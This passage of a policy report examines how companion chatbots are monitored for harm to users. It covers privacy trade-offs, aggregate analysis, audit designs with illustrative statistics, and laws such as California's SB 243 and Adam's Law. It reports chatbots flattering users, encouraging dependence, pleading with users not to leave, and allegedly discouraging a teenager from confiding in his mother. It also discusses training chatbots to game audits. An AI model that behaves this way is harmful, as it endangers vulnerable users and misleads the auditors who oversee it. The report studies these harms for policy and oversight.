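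Critics answer that people write to a chatbot because nobody is listening. A woman who had done this work for OpenAI told the Pulitzer Center that she felt she was reading people's diaries for a living. Since most people are not in danger, even a good detector would expose many harmless conversations. In the random sample from Ash, five of the 11 conversations the judge flagged contained no risk. If users learn that a stranger may read what they write, some will stop confiding, perhaps including those most in need of help.

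Specifying who reads the conversation resolves much of the disagreement. ChatGPT already has to process the earlier messages to write its next reply. A detector that reads the same text, changes that reply and keeps no record gives nobody new access to the user's secrets, so the privacy objection to it is weak. The objection is much stronger when an employee reads the conversation. It is stronger still when the company contacts someone in the user's life, such as a teenager's parent, who may help but may also be the cause of the teenager's distress.

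In August 2025, OpenAI sent conversations about planned violence against others to human reviewers, who could refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". Trusted Contact is a compromise, because users agree to it in advance and choose who will be told. But someone who hides their distress from everyone has little reason to name a contact, so the feature may miss people like Rottenberg.

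Nobody seems to have measured how many users would stop confiding because of an alert system, though that could determine whether the system is worth using. If it brought help to 100 people but led 1,000 others in similar danger to keep silent, it could do more harm than good, and the company would see only the 100 in its logs.

### Counting patterns without reading the conversations

Companies can learn how common a harm is without letting employees read anyone's conversations. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool built for this purpose. A language model writes a short description of the relevant behaviour in each conversation. The software converts the descriptions into numbers and groups those with similar meanings. A language model summarises each group, using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations, and the researchers see only the summaries. When they studied the potential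 to distort beliefs, this process reduced 7,200 conversations to 132 group summaries. In most groups, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

OpenAI's study of emotional use kept only the classifiers' results, linked to an internal user number, so the researchers could follow the same person for months without storing what that person had written.

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately for privacy reasons, so they couldn't see dependence that grew over several weeks. OpenAI's researchers could see it, but only by building a record of each person's emotional life, even if that record consisted entirely of yes and no answers.

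Developers can still use totals to improve chatbots. Anthropic can use the 8% figure for relationships to decide which subjects to work on first, and Transluce drew on similar anonymised information for its simulated users. But an analyst who learns from a total that 300,000 conversations a day involve a severely vulnerable user can't reach any of those users. Outsiders also can't check the labels without seeing some transcripts, and neither Anthropic nor Slingshot AI has published any. They have to trust that the company looked for the right harms and that its software recognised them.

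## Audits: what has to be examined besides the filter

Outsiders can't repeat the counts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Slingshot AI have published from their own logs. An audit lets someone outside the company check how its chatbot behaves. But if the auditor only runs labelled messages through the filter, the audit will cover little besides forbidden content. To judge manner, omissions, timing and patterns, an auditor has to use the product as customers do and then find out how the company responded to its alarms.

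### What an auditor needs

| What the auditor examines | A failure it would expose |
|---|---|
| The consumer app with memory switched on | Safeguards that work in a fresh conversation but weaken once the chatbot recalls a user's old grievances or delusions |
| Test accounts that stay in use for weeks | Growing pressure to return, or support for the user in every quarrel |
| Varied user profiles | Condescension towards people who write less fluently, or distress missed in another dialect |
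| A written standard for good replies | A question the chatbot should have asked, or a referral that came five turns late |
| Clinicians' grades, with their agreement | A good score that depends on who did the grading |
| Records of what followed each alarm | Alarms that nobody acts on |
| Outcomes for real users | Replies that satisfy every rule and still leave people lonelier or without help |

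Published tests rarely include both memory and weeks of use. Transluce had access to the consumer apps of three companies, but its test conversations averaged about 20 messages. A chatbot could pass such a test and still, in the fifth week, bring up a user's stored complaints about her sister unprompted.

A written standard is useful only if two people apply it similarly, and consistency seems hardest to achieve for omissions. The two trainees who set the rules for Lyu and colleagues independently rated 94 items. Their kappa was 0.59 for the rule on crisis resources and 0.50 for the rule on referrals, compared with 0.72 for the rule against encouraging self-harm or disordered eating and 0.88, based on only five positive cases, for the rule on medicine doses. They settled 52 of the 94 items with a tie-breaking procedure they had agreed on in advance. An auditor who published only an overall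 agreement figure would hide how uncertain the grades for omissions are.

Records of alarms help show whether a system failed to detect danger or detected it and failed to act. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* mentions a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts got no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. The company's records would show which failure occurred in that test, as they would for the alerts that Fowler's testers never received.

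Auditors have to get data on outcomes from users. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend measuring what users do and using questionnaires to measure what they feel and believe. For a companion chatbot, the measures could include hours of sleep, time with friends, and whether someone who received a crisis number called it. Logs contain little of this information, so the auditor would need users who agree to answer questions over several weeks.

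### One audit design, with illustrative numbers

The numbers in this design are invented. An auditor writes 60 user profiles by combining 12 situations, such as exam stress, a break-up or early mania, with five backgrounds that differ in age, dialect and how openly the person talks. Each profile gets an ordinary paid account with memory switched on. Language models play 48 of the users and trained testers play the other 12, so the auditor can partly check whether the chatbot treats users played by models differently.

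Each account has 24 conversations, four a week for six weeks, for a total of 1,440 across all accounts. In eight of the 24, the user hints at distress at a turn the auditor chose in advance. In these 480 conversations, the auditor can count the turns from the hint to the first suitable reply without asking experts afterwards where the risk began. Three clinicians grade every conversation against the written standard, which takes 720 hours in total at ten minutes per reading.

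Suppose that a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations and that the graders recognise it in a share *s* of those cases. The chance of finding at least one case in *n* unrelated conversations is

1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ.

If the failure occurs in 1% of conversations and the graders never miss it, the auditor needs 299 conversations for a 95% chance of finding it. If they recognise 80% of cases, the auditor needs 373.

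Conversations on the same account are related, however. They share a user, a history and a stored memory, so 24 of them provide less information than 24 conversations with different people. If each account has *m* conversations and the correlation between them is ρ, then *n* conversations are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

unrelated ones. The table assumes a correlation of 0.1, a failure rate of 1% and graders who recognise 80% of cases.

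| Where the failure can occur | Number tested | Worth this many unrelated cases | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any conversation | 1,440 | 436 | 97% |
| Conversations with a hint of distress | 480 | 282 | 90% |
| The six-week history of an account | 60 | 60 | 38% |

The last row covers relational patterns such as encouraging dependence. The auditor's 1,440 conversations make up only 60 account histories, so the auditor would probably miss a pattern that appears in one account in a hundred. A 95% chance of detecting it would take 373 accounts. An audit large enough to find rude or late replies can therefore be far too small to rule out a harm that takes weeks to develop.

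The correlation is also a guess. If it is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the 97% in the first row falls to about 77%. An auditor should estimate the correlation in a small trial before choosing how many accounts to open, and spend any extra money on more accounts instead of more conversations per account.

Finding a failure is also easier than measuring how often it occurs. If the graders recorded 14 failures in the 1,440 conversations, the observed rate would be about 1%, but a plausible range for the true rate would be 0.4% to 2.4%. Recording 20 failures in a second audit would not show that the chatbot had become worse. The auditor could run the same 60 profiles with memory switched off to find out whether memory contributes to the failures, but this would double the work.

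The auditor then matches the 480 hints with the company's internal records. Suppose the classifier raised an alarm after 400 of them, but the chatbot's next reply changed after only 250. A test of the classifier alone would show that it caught 83% of the hints, although the user received a different reply after only 52%. The company would therefore need to repair the connection between the alarm and the chatbot before buying a better classifier.

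No real people use these accounts, so the auditor can't use them to measure whether the chatbot makes people's lives better or worse. That requires a separate trial with consenting adults. One group could use the current chatbot and another a version that flatters less. The trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.20, the size Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found for flattery and social satisfaction.

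### Protocols and proof in current law

Current laws on companion chatbots mostly require a crisis protocol. They say much less about finding out whether it works.

| Law | Duty to have a crisis protocol | Duty to measure whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Yes | None stated |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Yes, and the company must publish details | A yearly count of referrals, from July 2027 |
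| California's Adam's Law, mostly in force from July 2027, for users under 18 | Yes, with extra steps if the danger is imminent | A risk assessment before release, and an audit of large companies by 2029 |

New York's statute, *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025), requires companies to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A chatbot that detects one must refer the user to a crisis service. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law doesn't define an "expression" of self-harm or explain what is reasonable beyond the referral. A company could argue that a remark like Lena's about not seeing much point in anything doesn't count. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

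The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they have for suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals is a poor measure of help. Ten thousand referrals could mean that 10,000 people each saw one, or that 100 people each saw 100, as Adam Raine reportedly did. If the number fell the following year, users might be safer, or the detector might be missing more people at risk. The count also doesn't show how many turns users waited for a referral.

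The act also requires companies to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the act does not specify which methods are suitable. An earlier version, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, would have required regular audits by independent third parties, but the final act does not.

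### What Adam's Law adds

California's governor signed Adam's Law, named after Raine, on September 10, 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes some general-purpose chatbots (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Companies must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children.

The law covers several harms that message filters were not built to catch. *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from praising a child excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming to understand the child in a special way, or discouraging breaks. A chatbot also must not discourage a child from taking health or safety concerns to a suitable adult. ChatGPT allegedly did this when it advised Raine not to open up to his mother.

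The default settings also limit exposure, regardless of what any message contains. A child can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation into the next. Only a parent can change these settings. A company that wants memory on by default for users aged 16 and over must first add controls to keep memory from weakening the safeguards. An auditor would need to test accounts with memory on as well as off, because some parents will switch it on.

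If a company determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or both. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents, but the text of the law lets them choose the crisis line instead. A direct connection is closer than a phone number in a reply to the handover Holly Wilcox described, although the child still has to use it.

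Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the chatbot's risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. If the company relies only on public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests. The first independent audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before release for a chatbot that comes out later. Further audits follow every two years, or sooner if a major change increases the risk.

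Auditors get access to the documents they reasonably need. Their report must describe the company's policies, any material departures from the law, and the company's tests of whether its protections work. This last requirement comes closest to a duty to measure, but the company can choose the tests, and the law sets no pass mark. It doesn't require auditors to open test accounts, use them for weeks, employ clinicians or follow real users. A company could satisfy an auditor by testing its crisis protocol in 20-turn conversations and carefully documenting the results, without examining whether users become dependent over two months.

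Outsiders will see little of the audit results. The company must post a high-level summary online and send a more detailed one to the attorney general, who can demand the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a June 2026 version of the bill would have required annual audits and let qualified researchers see the reports, but the final law does neither. It also exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, probably including most makers of specialised companion apps, from audits until 2032.

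Who may conduct these audits depends partly on another bill, AB 1405. Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section, and AB 1405 determines which one applies. The version that applies without AB 1405 has its own rules on auditors' independence. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor has also signed laws creating a state registry for AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations. Registration could make it easier to find a qualified auditor, but it doesn't determine what the auditor should test.

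### Other rules, inquiries and enforcement

Other states are also adding rules. Colorado's 2026 law requires publicly available chatbots to estimate users' ages, according to Eichen and Leong. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists Connecticut's SB 5 among the laws that limit what companion apps may do.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to let people know they are talking to an AI system. It also bans certain manipulative techniques that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot reply that pleads with a user not to leave might fall under the ban if someone could prove the harm, but neither provision requires a company to test how its chatbot treats a person in distress.

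China's internet regulator proposed more direct duties in its December 2025 draft rules for human-like AI services. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use. A person would have to take over the conversation if a user spoke explicitly of suicide. Large services would also undergo a security assessment. Assessing dependence would address a harmful relational pattern that the New York law does not cover, but it would also require providers to monitor users' emotional lives closely, which worries privacy advocates.

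The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) reports that the commission sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. According to the FTC, it asked how these companies evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions, enforce their own rules and use personal information from conversations. The answers could reveal whether any company tests for harms that develop over weeks. The inquiry is a study, not an enforcement case, and the commission does not appear to have published its findings.

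The commission has since subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links the subpoenas to concern about the risks of frontier models. That investigation seems to be separate from the one on companions.

There seems to be no published enforcement action yet under SB 243 or New York's companion law. Italy fined Replika €5 million under European data protection law, and Mills connects the fine to age verification. The case shows that a regulator can act against a companion app, but checking users' ages doesn't reveal how the chatbot treats them.

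The closest thing to a published outside audit is Transluce's evaluation, which the companies joined voluntarily. Transluce released its transcripts, grading standards, simulated profiles and a template of its contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also disclosed the conditions of the work under AEF-1, a standard for reporting an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. Readers can therefore check what the companies allowed, which they won't be able to do with a confidential report under Adam's Law. However, the evaluation doesn't cover use over weeks or outcomes for real users.

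### Objections to broader audits

At an assumed $150 an hour, the clinicians in the illustrative design would cost $108,000, and the trial with 800 users would probably cost more. The clinicians' fees would be about 0.02% of one year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The maker of a small companion app would find them harder to pay, even though its users may be more attached to the app than ChatGPT's users are to ChatGPT.

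Shared profiles and grading standards could reduce the cost for small companies, and software can do some of the reading. *DialogGuard* (Luo and Laban, 2026) presents a free tool, tried by twelve practitioners, in which model judges score replies for manipulation, psychological distress and other harms, and give reasons that a practitioner can check. Model judges and clinicians often disagree about tone, so such a tool would be safer for selecting conversations to read than for replacing the readers.

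Audits cost governments money as well. The California Senate Appropriations Committee expected "major costs annually" from a plan for the attorney general to publish reports on the audits (*SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026). In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork that is hard to comply with and protects children poorly. Adam's Law deals with part of this problem by accepting an audit of similar scope done for another law. States could go further by agreeing on one set of tests.

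The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) records that an industry coalition including TechNet opposed SB 300, a bill to tighten SB 243, because there had not yet been a chance to see how the original law worked. That is a reasonable argument against changing a standard every year. It is also a reason to measure the law's effects, since a yearly count of referrals won't show whether SB 243 has helped anyone.

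Companies worry that auditors will expose trade secrets. A filter's exact thresholds could help people evade it, and its training data may be valuable. Adam's Law therefore lets companies restrict copying and require auditors to read documents on the premises. But auditors can get much of what they need from the chatbot's replies, which any customer can see. For example, an auditor could publish the typical delay between a hint of distress and a suitable reply without revealing the threshold that produced it.

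User privacy is harder to reconcile with a full audit. Conversations that a company keeps for auditors can also reach people the users never expected to see them. Brinsa reports a $10 million bid in Character.AI's bankruptcy for assets that include users' past chats. The sale would go ahead only if the records could be transferred without new consent from the users. Test accounts avoid most of this problem because they contain no user's private information. For the rest of the audit, an auditor could examine the chats of users who consent and have the company supply totals for everyone else. Users who consent will differ from those who don't, so this would make the audit somewhat less accurate.

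No one has agreed how much flattery or dependence is too much. Adam's Law prohibits praise "disproportionate to the context", which two graders may interpret differently. It also counts psychological harm as a covered harm only if it is severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child", although the children most at risk may not react as that child would. Without an agreed threshold, an auditor can't fairly pass or fail a chatbot.

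An audit can still be useful without that verdict. The auditor can report how often each behaviour occurred, how closely the graders agreed, and whether the rate has changed since the last version. A regulator could set limits for behaviours whose effects clinicians understand well, which include half of those Transluce measured. For the others, it could require companies only to publish figures until there is better evidence of harm.

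A limit of zero failures would not work. In 2025 California's governor vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct. He feared the bill could amount to a total ban. Testing could hardly have shown that a chatbot met that standard. Even if the illustrative audit found no failures in its 1,440 conversations, the true failure rate could be nearly 0.9%.

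Companies may also train their chatbots to pass the audit. Publishing every profile, as Transluce did, makes this easier. An auditor could instead hold back half, as Rein and colleagues do with their test conversations, and replace the hidden half each year. A chatbot that did much better on the published half would probably have been trained on it. The company also shouldn't know which accounts belong to the auditor, at least until the six weeks are over and the auditor asks for the records of the alarms.

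Training a chatbot to pass the test may help real users if, for example, the standard requires it to notice sleeplessness and ask about it. But the chatbot may learn only what graders can easily see, such as putting a crisis number at the end of every reply. The trial with real users is the best protection against this, because a company can't raise the share of people who reach help just by adding the number more often.
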